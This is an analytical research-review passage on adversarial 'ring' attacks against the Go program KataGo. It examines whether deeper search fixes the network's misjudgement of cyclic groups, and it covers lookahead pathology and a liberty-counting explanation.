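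Pelrine learned the gift attack and used it to beat the same network at one visit. Several human attempts against the network at 256 and 512 visits failed. The attackers easily set up the shapes and kept the rest of the board stable, but the network never made the gift. These were only a handful of games. The trained adversary did far better at 512 visits, so part of the difficulty was imitating it precisely enough.

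### Other reasons why the adversary wins less often

Against the 2022 network, the cyclic adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so chance could explain the difference between them, but not the overall decline. Better judgement of rings is one possible cause of the decline, and Wang and colleagues point out three others.

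The adversary's usual search models a victim that doesn't search, so the model becomes less accurate as the victim searches more. Wang and colleagues tested an older version of the adversary, trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. Its win rate fell as the victim's search increased, but it won every game when it used the recursive variant. Over that range, then, the victim's extra search helped more by making the adversary's model less accurate than by repairing the victim's play.

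The same problem shows up at a million visits. In one set of 50 games at that setting, the adversary lost nine, and Pelrine found that in five of those it had trapped a ring and reached a winning position, then let the ring escape. When Wang and colleagues ran the recursive variant on those five positions, it found the winning move in two by simulating ten visits of the victim's search, and in all five by simulating 100,000. If the adversary had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. The victim's search still contributed to the escapes, because it had to find the way out once the adversary had left it open.

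A victim that searches far more than those the adversary trained against is also an unfamiliar opponent. The final adversary's training used victims with up to 131,072 visits, so it never faced either of the larger settings in training.

The last possibility is that a victim with more search builds fewer rings, and so avoids the danger without judging it any better. This looks unlikely to be the main cause at 1,600 visits, since the ten lost games that Wang and colleagues reviewed all contained a ring or a ring with one stone missing, but that may not be true at a million visits.

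The victim might have done better at ten million visits than the match results suggest if it had searched on a single thread. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran the million-visit victim on 10 parallel search threads and the ten-million-visit victim on 1,024. At equal visits, more threads tend to weaken play. KataGo's official release notes, *Releases*, describe one cause. When other threads have already taken all the good moves, the remaining threads have to search poor ones, and the poor values they return can distort the averages enough to hide a tactic. Version 1.9 reduced this problem but did not remove it.

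### Searching the lost positions again

None of the three explanations applies when a fixed position is searched again, because no adversary is playing and the ring is already on the board. Wang and colleagues took ten games that the victim had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each, the expert found the last position from which the victim could still have won with best play. He chose positions where the difference between right and wrong moves was fairly clear. In many others, the victim can postpone the decision with a threat that the opponent must answer, so the top-ranked move gives little evidence of whether the search has detected the danger.

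They then searched each position with more visits and recorded whether the top-ranked move was correct, wrong or inconclusive. A second test used six shorter traps, in which the ring was captured three moves after the decisive mistake.

| Visits | Ten positions: correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Six short traps: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
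| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The search still had not solved the last of the six short traps at a million visits. It found the right move at 2.5 million and again at ten million.

Wang and colleagues consider a search of 500,000 visits easily feasible. They say a ten-million-visit search takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so 500,000 visits would take more than three minutes at the same rate. That is slow for a casual game but practical for analysis, and stronger hardware would reduce the time.

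This is the best direct evidence that search repairs errors about rings, but it comes from only ten positions. Eight successes in a random sample of ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and this sample was not random, because an expert chose the positions by hand for their clear answers. The victim had also already got every one of them wrong once at 1,600 visits. MCTS involves some chance, so a second search at 1,600 might have solved one or two by luck, but that would not explain a steady rise from two correct moves to eight.

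In one of the ten positions, the improvement was not steady. The search ranked the right move first at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive move first at 100,000, and the right move first again at 250,000. This reversal is fairly mild, because an inconclusive move doesn't lose the game, but it shows that a search can find the right move at one budget and miss it at twice that budget.

The short traps were, if anything, harder to solve than the other ten positions. At 100,000 visits, the search had solved only two of the six, although the capture was three moves away. If 200 moves are legal at each turn, there are eight million sequences of three moves, so the search was still selective when it found the answers. But a search whose priors favoured the moves leading to the capture would have needed a tiny fraction of those visits. The number of moves to the capture is evidently a poor guide to how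 much search a position needs.

Still, deep search seems to remove the shortest traps from real games. The six came from a random sample of 25 games that the adversary had won against victims with little search. In a matching sample of 25 wins against the ten-million-visit victim, moves-to-capture was always at least five. Wang and colleagues conclude that search is useful for making an agent more robust, but not a full solution. The ten positions came from an older adversary that had trained only against shallow search. Positions from the final adversary's games were much harder, and KataGo failed to solve five of them even with a billion visits.

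### Correcting value estimates during the search

When ordinary MCTS uncovers a value-head error in a position, it corrects only the estimates along the path back to the root. Other branches may contain the same local fight, but their estimates stay wrong until the search works out each branch separately. KataGo's developers have added several methods that spread or improve these corrections.

Subtree value bias correction sorts the positions in the tree into groups that share the same last two moves and the same arrangement of stones around the latest one. For each group, the program keeps a running average E of the difference between the network's first estimate and the value that the search later found deeper down. It then adjusts the first estimate V of any position n in the group:

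V′(n) = V(n) − λ · E

Suppose the network rates positions after a certain local exchange at 0.6, and deeper search keeps finding about 0.2, so the average error is 0.4. With λ at 0.45, the value Tseng and colleagues list for their victims, a new position that the network rates at 0.6 enters the averages as 0.42. If the search has exposed the error in one branch, it can therefore lower its estimate for a ring in another.

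KataGo's developer announced the method in the forum post *KataGo v1.7.0 is released* and estimated the gain at 20 to 60 Elo for many networks and settings. He added that the result loosely contradicted his earlier remarks about such simple heuristics. KataGo's official notes give a gain of 20 to 50 Elo for searches of several thousand visits, which corresponds to winning about 53% to 57% of games against the unimproved version.

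Grouping positions by local pattern can also apply a correction to positions it doesn't fit. KataGo 1.16.4, from 2025, no longer uses the method on positions that follow a pass. A pass has no location on the board, so it has no surrounding pattern to distinguish one such position from another.

A second method, uncertainty weighting, uses extra network outputs to estimate the value head's likely error. The search gives less weight to values with larger estimated errors. For example, if one leaf has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, and another has a value of −0.6 and a weight of 1, the weighted average is −0.1, whereas the plain average is 0.15. The method can only help with rings if the estimated errors are large for ring positions. The error estimates are trained on self-play games, which contain hardly any rings, so they may well be too small for those positions. The reported gain of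 roughly 75 Elo in KataGo version 1.9 covers all of that version's search changes together, with no separate figure for uncertainty weighting.

Another change merges positions reached by different move orders, so the search evaluates each position once and uses the result for every route to it. The gain ranged from zero to nearly 100 Elo, depending on the hardware and thinking time.

These figures all measure general playing strength, not performance on known blind spots. Tseng and colleagues list value bias correction and uncertainty weighting as switched on for their victims, and the gift and ring attacks still worked. The two methods may have made those attacks harder, but nobody seems to have run the same matches with the methods switched off.

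KataGo 1.16.4 added an experimental cache of evaluations, off by default, which is the feature aimed most directly at blind spots. A user analysing a game can step forward through a variation until KataGo finds a good move that it had missed. When the user steps back, the search of the earlier position is far more likely to find that move too. The cache helps only after the user or the search has gone far enough down the right line to expose the error. For eight of the ten ring positions, an unguided search needed between 5,000 and 500,000 visits to expose it.

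## The view that deeper search inherits value errors

Until a search reaches the capture of a doomed ring, it relies only on the value head's estimates, nearly all of which rate the ring as safe. On this view, extra visits before that point repeat the error instead of correcting it, so the agent plays the losing move as confidently as it would have without searching.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared error

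Averaging improves an estimate when the errors differ from one leaf to the next. Suppose each leaf value has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The typical error of the average over n leaves is then

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each leaf estimate has a typical error of σ = 0.3 and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging 10,000 leaves reduces the typical error to 0.003. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the typical error stays at about 0.28, hardly better than a single estimate, and adding more leaves makes almost no difference.

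Errors about rings are probably very strongly correlated, because the same feature causes them. In the online discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports that in many misjudged positions, editing the board to break the ring removes the error, even when the stones inside stay surrounded. Most moves elsewhere on the board leave the ring intact, so most positions in the search tree still contain the feature that causes the error. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent AlphaZero-style program, by hand. All three badly misjudged rings, so averaging the estimates of several programs probably wouldn't cancel the error either.

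### How many visits it takes to see the capture

Suppose White can capture Black's ring, but only by playing one particular move at each of several turns. Black's moves in between don't matter, because they all lose. If the value head rates every position before the capture as equally good for Black, the search divides its visits in proportion to the priors. When White's key moves have priors p₁, p₂, …, pₖ, the line that contains all of them gets about

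N · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ

of the N visits. With four key moves at 1% each, the product is one in 100 million, so the search needs about 100 million visits to see the capture once.

This figure depends heavily on the priors. If each move has a prior of 3%, 1.2 million visits are enough, while at 0.5% the search needs 1.6 billion. If White can play the four moves in any order, 24 sequences lead to the capture, so with priors of 1% the search needs only about four million visits.

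Self-play training does little to raise these priors. As *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* points out, the visit shares used to train the policy head improve only for moves that the search has tried at least once. The network therefore can't learn to look for a capture that the training searches never reach.

Equal values are also a favourable assumption. White's key moves may look slightly worse than the alternatives, for instance because they give up points elsewhere. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the split of visits that the search approaches as the one that gives every move the same score under the selection rule. If a key move with prior p looks worse than the alternatives by a gap Δ, equal scores imply that, for large N, it gets about

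n = c · p · √N / Δ

of the N visits to its position. To give the move n visits, the search therefore has to visit the position about (nΔ / cp)² times. Every additional key move squares the requirement again.

The table shows how many visits the search needs to reach the capture once, with priors of 1% and c = 1.1. Values run from −1 to +1, so the gap of 0.1 corresponds to five percentage points in the chance of winning.

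| White's key moves | All moves look equal | Each key move looks 0.1 worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 240 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 5 million |
| 3 | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 100 million | 3 × 10³² |

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) proves that AlphaZero's selection rule can be this slow. In its example, the agent moves along a chain and at each step can either leave for a fixed reward or continue. In a chain of 20 steps, leaving at once pays 0.95, leaving one step later pays 0.90, and so on down to zero at the last step, but continuing to the end pays 1. Each step along the best path looks like a mistake until the search reaches the end. With equal priors, reaching it takes more than 10²⁰⁰ visits, although a binary tree of that depth has only about a million paths. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) introduced the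 chain to show a similar weakness in UCT, an older selection rule that doesn't use priors.

The chain is a worst case built to mislead the search, and it involves no value network. Real Go positions are unlikely to penalize every step of the right path so regularly. The bound would not apply to a search that never revisited a finished line, although Orseau and Munos note that such a search would still have to revisit positions in an endless tree. Still, the proof shows that the guarantee for unlimited search means little in practice.

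### How quickly the verdict changes

Once the search has found the loss, its evaluation of the move can change quickly. Suppose Black's favoured move has 10,000 visits and an average winning chance of 0.99, and the best alternative is worth 0.95. If every further visit to the favoured move ends in the capture and scores zero, about 421 more visits, or 4% more search, will lower its average to 0.95 and eliminate its lead, since 9,900 / 10,421 = 0.95. Most of the further visits will end that way, because the selection rule now favours the capturing moves at White's turns.

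The move the agent plays may take longer to change. If the agent plays the most-visited move, the alternative first has to overtake a move with more than 10,000 visits. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* lists this delay among the weaknesses of choosing by visit counts. Choosing by a cautious lower bound on value, as some KataGo agents do, can shorten the delay.

This arithmetic may explain why the victim's forecast often collapses just one move before the capture. With four key moves at 1% each, the search needs 100 million visits to find the loss. Each key move White plays divides that number by 100, first to a million, then to 10,000 and then to 100. A victim with 4,096 visits per move will usually miss the loss until only one key move is left. It then has thousands more visits than it needs, enough for its forecast to fall from 99% to near zero in a single turn.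 In this model, searching 100 times as much reveals the loss one key move earlier, which helps only if Black can still save the ring at that point.

Black can also push the capture back beyond the search's reach by making a threat that White has to answer. KataGo's documentation describes this as the horizon effect, a problem since the early days of computer chess, in which the losing side plays useless or even harmful moves that delay the loss. It may explain some of the swings in the victim's forecast during the ko fight described earlier, since each exchange could have moved the capture out of the search's reach or back into it.

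### Where KataGo's search departs from the model

KataGo's penalty on untried moves makes the capture harder to reach than it is in the model. With the penalty, a move with a prior of 1% gets its first visit after about 350 visits to its position instead of 100, so the four-move line needs about 350 million visits. A later version of KataGo tries new moves sooner when the known ones turn out worse than expected. That may not help much here, because White's known moves look hopeless from the start and turn out no worse than expected.

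The merging of move orders and the bias correction described earlier also make the capture easier to find, as does the "optimistic" policy head in networks since June 2023. KataGo trains this head mainly on turns where the player to move did surprisingly well over roughly the next six turns, and the search uses its priors for both sides. According to the documentation, the head adds 40 to 90 Elo and may make the search check more often for surprising tactics. If it raised White's four priors from 1% to 3%, finding the capture would take 1/81 as many visits. But the head is trained on self-play, where such captures hardly ever occur, and it came too late for the main experiments on the 2022 network.

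A feature that helps in ordinary positions may work against the search here. Since 2021, KataGo has scaled the exploration constant c according to how much the values below a position vary. If the network evaluates nearly every leaf as an easy win for Black, the values vary little and c shrinks. With a fixed c, the exploration bonus would outweigh the small differences between moves, and the search would spread its visits more widely.

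The uncertainty estimates described earlier have a related weakness. KataGo trains them to predict how far the network's short-term forecast will differ from the search's values over roughly the next six turns. If the capture comes later than that, or the training searches also miss it, the training target shows only a small error.

### Results at a million visits and above

The win rates of 82% and 72% against the 2022 network each come from 50 games, in which the adversary used its usual 600 visits per move. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each win rate.

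| Victim's visits per move | Search threads | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| 10 million | 1,024 | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% |

With ten million visits per move, the victim searched more than 16,000 times as many positions as the adversary and still lost most of the games. Wang and colleagues note that ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search even against professionals.

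*Adversarial policies in Go* shows eight games at ten million visits. The adversary wins six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and loses the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. These margins suggest that the same kind of capture still decides the games.

Wang and colleagues then took five positions from randomly chosen games that the adversary had won against the million-visit victim. Each was the last position from which the victim could still have won. They gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in each, and it chose a losing move every time. At the speed given earlier for consumer hardware, a search of that size takes more than four days.

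Five positions are a very small sample. Even if a billion visits solved half of all such positions, five failures in a row would happen about once in 32 tries. All five came from games that the victim lost, so they are probably harder than the average ring position. But if the search needed only a little more time, it should have solved at least some of them with a thousand times as many visits as the victim used in the game.

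### How the adversary keeps the capture out of reach

The adversary's training rewarded well-hidden captures, because the victim's search kept growing in the later stages.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the traps had become longer by comparing the number of moves to capture in the two samples of 25 wins mentioned earlier, one against victims with little search and one against the ten-million-visit victim. They replaced one game that had an unusually complicated triple ko. They counted moves up to the fastest possible capture, including any delaying moves the victim played.

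Mean moves-to-capture was 6.36 in the low-search games and 8.36 in the high-search games, with standard deviations of 2.87 and 2.69. The p-value is 0.0143, so if there were no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison in 70. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.4 to 3.6 moves. The expert on the team also found the high-search positions more complex, with more plausible moves outside the main line.

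Adding two moves to a sequence usually adds one by White. In the model where each key move has a prior of 1%, one more key move multiplies the search required by 100, so a capture eight moves away, with four key moves by White, would take about 100 million visits to find. If the five billion-visit positions were of similar length, their key moves probably had priors below 1% or looked worse than the alternatives.

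Part of the difference may come from which games the adversary wins. A victim with more search escapes more of the short traps, so long traps make up a larger share of its defeats. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect cannot be substantial, because the adversary won 76.7% of its games in this setting, but it could be larger than they suggest. If trap lengths follow a bell curve with the spread of the low-search sample, and the adversary lost every game with a trap in the shortest 23%, the average trap length among its wins would rise by about 1.1 moves, which is more than half of the difference. Even this extreme case leaves nearly a full move unexplained.

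The adversary also has room to improve, because it did not use the recursive variant of its search in the games at a million visits and above. Simulating 100 of the victim's visits at each of the victim's turns would take about 60,000 extra evaluations per move, far fewer than the million that the victim uses. Wang and colleagues tried the recursive variant with a weaker adversary against a victim with 8,192 visits, playing 48 games at each setting. The adversary's win rate tended to rise with the number of simulated visits, although not at every step.

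### What the falling win rates show

In favour of deeper search, the adversary's win rate falls as the victim searches more. The same happened when later networks, which had trained on ring positions, played adversaries that the researchers had retrained to beat them.

| KataGo network | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 97.3% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
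| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |

The 17.5% comes from only 40 games, so it is uncertain, but the overall trend is clear. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives the figures for the December 2023 network. However, Tseng and colleagues trained another ring adversary that still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

Search also seems to help much less against ring attacks than against normal opponents. The fall from 97.3% to 72% equals about 460 Elo points, or 135 for each tenfold increase in search. The corresponding gains for the May and December 2023 networks are about 180 and 230 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains about 834 points in ordinary play between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, which is roughly 490 for each tenfold increase. The comparison is rough, and part of the gap may come from diminishing returns at very high visit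 counts and from the 1,024 threads, which probably weakened the ten-million-visit victim.

Although search has benefits, Wang and colleagues do not consider it a practical defence against this attack. People who hold the two views can accept all these results and still disagree about what counts as a repair. Someone analysing a single position may be satisfied with a search that finds the saving move within 500,000 visits, as it did in eight of the ten positions described earlier, but a player whose opponent chooses the positions also needs enough computation to escape the next trap.

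Deeper search also increases the computation needed to develop the attack. When Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against one of their own defended networks, quadrupling the victim's search to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the training computation, mostly because games against a slower victim take more computation to play. But the attacker needs the extra computation only once, during training, while the defender needs it on every move of every game.

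## The view that deeper search can make decisions worse

Extra search that repeats an error wastes computation but doesn't change the decision. In lookahead pathology, the agent would have chosen a better move if it had stopped searching earlier. Theorists have proved that this happens in some artificial games. The evidence from trained agents is much more limited, and the most relevant comes from Go endgames without rings.

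### Artificial games in which deeper search fails

Classical chess programs choose moves by minimax. They look a fixed number of moves ahead, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and work backwards, assuming each player takes the best option. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), Beal and Nau found around 1980 that this procedure can amplify the errors in the estimates.

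Suppose every position offers two moves. If the player to move can win, exactly one of the two wins, and otherwise both lose. The evaluation is wrong about the winner 10% of the time, independently for each position. One move back from these estimates, a lost position looks won if the evaluation gets either of its two successors wrong, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A won position looks lost only if the evaluation gets the winning move wrong and the losing move right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. Repeating the calculation gives an error rate of about 17% two moves back and about 27% four moves back.

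Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved a general version. In his trees, a player who can win always has m moves that keep the win and n that lose it. For almost every evaluation function, and all but finitely many choices of m and n, the chance of a correct decision approaches m/(m + n) as the search gets deeper, the same as choosing at random. Deeper searches are more likely to give all the moves the same value.

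This result assumed a particular pattern of errors. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, then showed the same effect in a playable game that Judea Pearl had devised to study the efficiency of search methods. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half, then the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If that square holds a one, whoever moved last wins. The natural way to evaluate a position is to count the ones left on the board.

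Nau also tested a variant in which neighbouring positions have similar prospects. He gave every move in the game tree a random value of +1 or −1 and put a 1 in each final square if the values along the path to it had a positive sum. The table shows how often minimax chose correctly with 14 moves left, in positions where one option won and the other lost.

| Moves searched | Pearl's game | Variant with similar neighbours |
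|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, searching twelve moves ahead is no better than choosing moves at random. Searching one move further gets close enough to the end of the game for the count to determine the winner. The count becomes far more accurate as the board shrinks, so the deeper searches used better estimates but still led to worse decisions.

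### The conditions for pathology

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues brought the competing explanations together in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). Pathology is most pronounced when each position offers many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation can return only a few distinct values.

*Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) explains how the number of moves and the coarseness combine. Each step of minimax keeps one of b values, where b is the number of moves, and discards the rest. High and low values disappear first, so if there were few distinct values at the start, only two remain after a few steps, and errors then grow as in the example above. A larger b speeds this up. Nau had proved in 1983 that, for evaluation functions with certain properties, any tree with the same, large enough number of moves at every position is pathological.

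Whether deeper search makes decisions worse also depends on when games can end. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran the same program with two evaluation functions. Minimax was pathological when the program recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that a pathological tree stops being pathological if each position has a high enough probability of ending the game. This helps explain why chess programs, which can reach checkmate early in a search, have gained so much from searching deeper. Go programs benefit less from this effect because capturing a group does not end the game.

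Pathological situations also occur in some real games. Nau and colleagues found them in two chess endgames, in a modified version of kalah (a board game played with seeds and pits) and in the 8-puzzle (a sliding-tile puzzle for one player).

### Critical win-loss games

All of this work concerned minimax, whereas KataGo averages. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether averaging searches can be pathological too. They studied UCT, the older form of MCTS without a policy network, which selects the move with the highest value of

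Q(s,a) + c · √(log N(s) / N(s,a))

Here c again controls how widely the search explores, and Q runs from 0 to 1. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the highest average, not the one with the most visits.

They invented a family of games called critical win-loss games, which have no draws. If the player to move is in a lost position, every move leaves it lost. If the player can win, one move chosen at random keeps the win, and each of the others turns it into a loss with probability γ, the critical rate. Mistakes are therefore impossible when γ = 0, and every winning position has exactly one winning move when γ = 1. The same rate applies to both players. The program generates positions only as the search reaches them, so the games can be very large.

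Their measure is the pathology index

P_j = δ_j / δ₁₀

where δ_j is the share of games in which a search of j iterations picks a correct first move. If accuracy falls from 90% at ten iterations to 60% at 10,000, the index is 0.67, and anything below 1 counts as pathological. The index can miss a late decline. An agent that goes from 60% to 80% and then back to 70% still scores 1.17.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that at γ = 1, a UCT search of N iterations is pathological whenever

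c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

This holds even if the evaluation gives the true winner of every position. A constant that large makes the exploration bonus outweigh any difference in value, so the search fills the tree evenly, layer by layer, and averages over good and bad replies. Minimax with perfect evaluations would never choose wrongly, so the errors come entirely from the averaging.

### How averaging hides the right move

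Take the case of two moves per position (b = 2) and γ = 1, which is also the simplest of Nau's trees from 1980. Let f(2d) be the share of positions, 2d moves ahead, that the player to move at the root can win. It follows the recurrence

f(2d + 2) = k² · f(2d) + 1 − k,  with k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b)

The exponent in the paper's closed formula is two too high, but the recurrence behind it is correct. Here k = 1/2, so searching two moves deeper gives a new share equal to a quarter of the old one plus a half. After the right move, the opponent has only losing replies, so the share at depth 2 is 1. After the wrong move, one of the opponent's two replies is a mistake that gives back the win, so the share is 0.5.

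| Depth | Winning share after the right move | After the wrong move | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.6875 | 0.656 | 0.031 |

Both shares approach two-thirds, and the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size with every two moves of depth. The deepest layers also contain most of the positions, so they largely determine the average.

In a complete tree, the right move's lead grows by one winning position with each layer. After 100 iterations, it is ahead by five or six out of about 50 positions under each move, which is usually enough to identify it. After 100,000 iterations, it is ahead by 15 or 16 out of about 50,000. The bottom layer is normally only partly filled at that point, and the count can shift by several dozen depending on which of that layer's positions the search reached first, so the choice is close to random.

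### What the experiments found

The theorem requires an extremely large exploration constant, c. It has to be about 330 for a search of 100 iterations and about 233,000 for 10,000 iterations, although the values it is weighed against differ by at most 1. Nguyen and Ramanujan therefore also ran UCT with much smaller constants.

They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and searched each game with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations. Most games were 50 moves deep, so the search rarely reached the end. To imitate a realistic evaluation, they took chess positions that the engine Stockfish rates as won or lost after a deep search, and collected the scores it gives them without search. They then gave each won position in the artificial game a random score from the won chess positions, and each lost position a random score from the lost ones.

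With these imperfect evaluations, pathology appeared at γ = 1 for every exploration constant and every number of moves per position in the main experiments. It persisted in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep. At γ = 0.9 it was clearest with many moves per position and heavy exploration, and at γ = 0.5 it was almost absent. When the search used the true winner of each position instead of a noisy score, pathology appeared only with heavy exploration. Minimax was also pathological in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

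UCT showed little or no pathology in games like those Pearl used, where minimax fails. The games tested had to fit in memory, and the largest were 20 moves deep with two moves per position. The difference between UCT and minimax may therefore be partly due to the games' small size.

### From artificial games to chess and Go

Nguyen and Ramanujan checked whether critical rates near 1 occur in real games. They sampled about 20,000 chess positions for each of several settings and used deep Stockfish searches to count how many alternatives to the best move changed the winner. The critical rate was above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of the positions. Later in the game, the rates clustered below 0.1 and above 0.9.

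These figures probably make chess look less forgiving than it is. The method treats any score above zero as a win and any score below zero as a loss, so it doesn't account for draws. If the best move in a level position keeps a tiny edge and nearly all the others give the opponent one, those others count as blunders, even if they all lead to a draw. The theorem also assumes a high blunder rate throughout the tree, which a high rate at one turn doesn't imply.

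KataGo's search also differs from UCT, most importantly by concentrating its visits on a few moves rather than filling the tree evenly. The theorem therefore does not apply to KataGo as people normally run it.

The experiments also differ from the ring problem in that each position in the artificial games received its own random error, whereas KataGo's value head makes the same mistake about a ring throughout the tree. Pathology in critical win-loss games therefore can't serve as a model of the cyclic blind spot.

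Go clearly meets only one of the three conditions, a very large number of possible moves. The other two are doubtful because KataGo's value head returns finely graded estimates, and nearby positions tend to have the same result, since most moves elsewhere on the board don't save a doomed ring. Close endgames are an exception, because when the margin is half a point, almost any mistake changes the winner.

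### Tests on trained networks

The nearest thing to a demonstration comes from close endgames. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo 1.12.4 on 22 endgame problems from a mathematical book on Go, and on modified versions that an exact solver can handle. In each one, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Most have only one or two winning moves, so the critical rate at the first move is close to 1.

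Husna and Müller tested two networks. The stronger one solved 58% of the original problems without search and 74% with 100 visits. They then doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400, and ran every setting five times. The stronger network's success rate rose at first and then started to fall. The much weaker network's success rate rose steadily but reached only about 60%.

One of the modified problems, which has four winning moves, shows such a reversal. KataGo started to choose one of them at about 1,600 visits, but with deeper search that move's value fell again and KataGo switched to a losing move. Throughout, it gave both winning and losing moves high chances of success, so small differences between inaccurate estimates decided the ranking. In that situation, more visits can turn a right choice into a wrong one as easily as the reverse. Husna and Müller suggest that in several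 of these endgames KataGo finds a correct move largely by chance.

This is evidence that a trained agent can do worse with more search on particular positions, but it's weak evidence for a general tendency. The set has only 22 problems, so each one changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and running the same problems five times doesn't make the set larger. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, describe the effect of scaling up search in Go as small improvements that were "not consistent", which is milder than a decline.

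The chess results are much larger and mostly favour search. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the AlphaZero type, with databases of perfect play for three- and four-piece endgames. In 4.7 million positions with a king and pawn on each side, the program with a strong 2021 network made 20,884 mistakes without search and 423 with 400 simulations per move.

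Small searches sometimes replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one position, the policy head gave the winning king move 7.3% and a drawing move 7.0%. The value head rated the drawing move slightly higher, so a short search switched to it, and a longer one switched back after evaluating the positions that followed. In another position, the search chose a drawing move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations and the winning move from 2,700 onwards. Anyone who tested only the small budgets would have concluded that search was harmful there. Haque and colleagues report that deep search eventually overcame the problem in the endgames they analysed.

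MuZero, which searches with a learned model instead of exact rules, declines more clearly. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports that MuZero kept improving with more simulations in Go and Gomoku (five in a row), but got worse after thousands of simulations in the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, possibly because the model's errors accumulated.

In other agents, more search simply stops helping. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes a network-guided agent for the card game Slay the Spire 2. Raising its search from 32 simulations to 128 or 256 in late-game positions changed the win rate by −0.3 and −0.2 percentage points, with margins of error of nearly ±3 points. *AlphaDefect* takes this as a sign that the agent is limited by its value estimates rather than by the amount of search.

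No published test seems to show a trained AlphaZero-style agent with exact rules getting steadily worse with more search across a large set of positions. For rings, the available evidence suggests that more search helps, since the adversary wins less often as KataGo's visits increase. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision accuracy against search effort before relying on a search in a new setting. Wang and colleagues' repeat searches of the ten lost ring positions provide a small version of that plot, and the number of correct moves never fell as visits increased.

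## What the network gets wrong about cyclic groups

KataGo needs so much search to save a ring because its network misjudges the ring so badly. The misjudgement has three main explanations: the network may count liberties by a method that fails on loops, its convolutional design may favour such a method, and its training games may contain too few rings to correct it. The best-supported account combines all three.

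### Counting liberties one step at a time

KataGo's 2022 network is mainly convolutional. In a convolutional layer, the values at each point depend only on the previous layer's values at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant liberty therefore crosses the board one point per layer, and training adjusts every layer separately. Wu compares this to the game of telephone.

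He suggests that the network learns to pass partial liberty counts along a group. If three liberties lie to the east of a stone and a fourth lies directly north of it, the network passes a count of four to the west. The counts travelling east are separate, so a stone's own contribution doesn't come straight back to it. A simple formula for this has stone i, with ℓᵢ liberties of its own, pass its neighbour j the count

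m(i→j) = ℓᵢ + the sum of m(k→i) over i's other neighbours k

The total at any stone is its own liberties plus all the counts that reach it. In a group shaped like a tree, the total is correct and stops changing once the counts from the ends of the branches have arrived. A ring has no ends, so the counts keep circulating and add the same liberties again each time around.

The sixteen-stone ring in the diagram near the start has 24 liberties, and the version with one corner stone removed has 23. For both, the table gives the formula's total at the corner stone diagonally opposite the gap. An empty point that touches two stones counts half for each.

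| Steps | Ring cut open (true count 23) | Closed ring (true count 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 7 | 23 | 22 |
| 8 | 23 | 26 |
| 16 | 23 | 50 |
| 32 | 23 | 98 |

The 2022 network has forty blocks of layers, so 32 steps would fit. Suppose White has filled all twenty outer points. The ring has four liberties left, but after 32 steps the formula gives 16. If the surrounding white stones have eight liberties, White will easily capture first, but by the faulty count Black is far ahead in the race.

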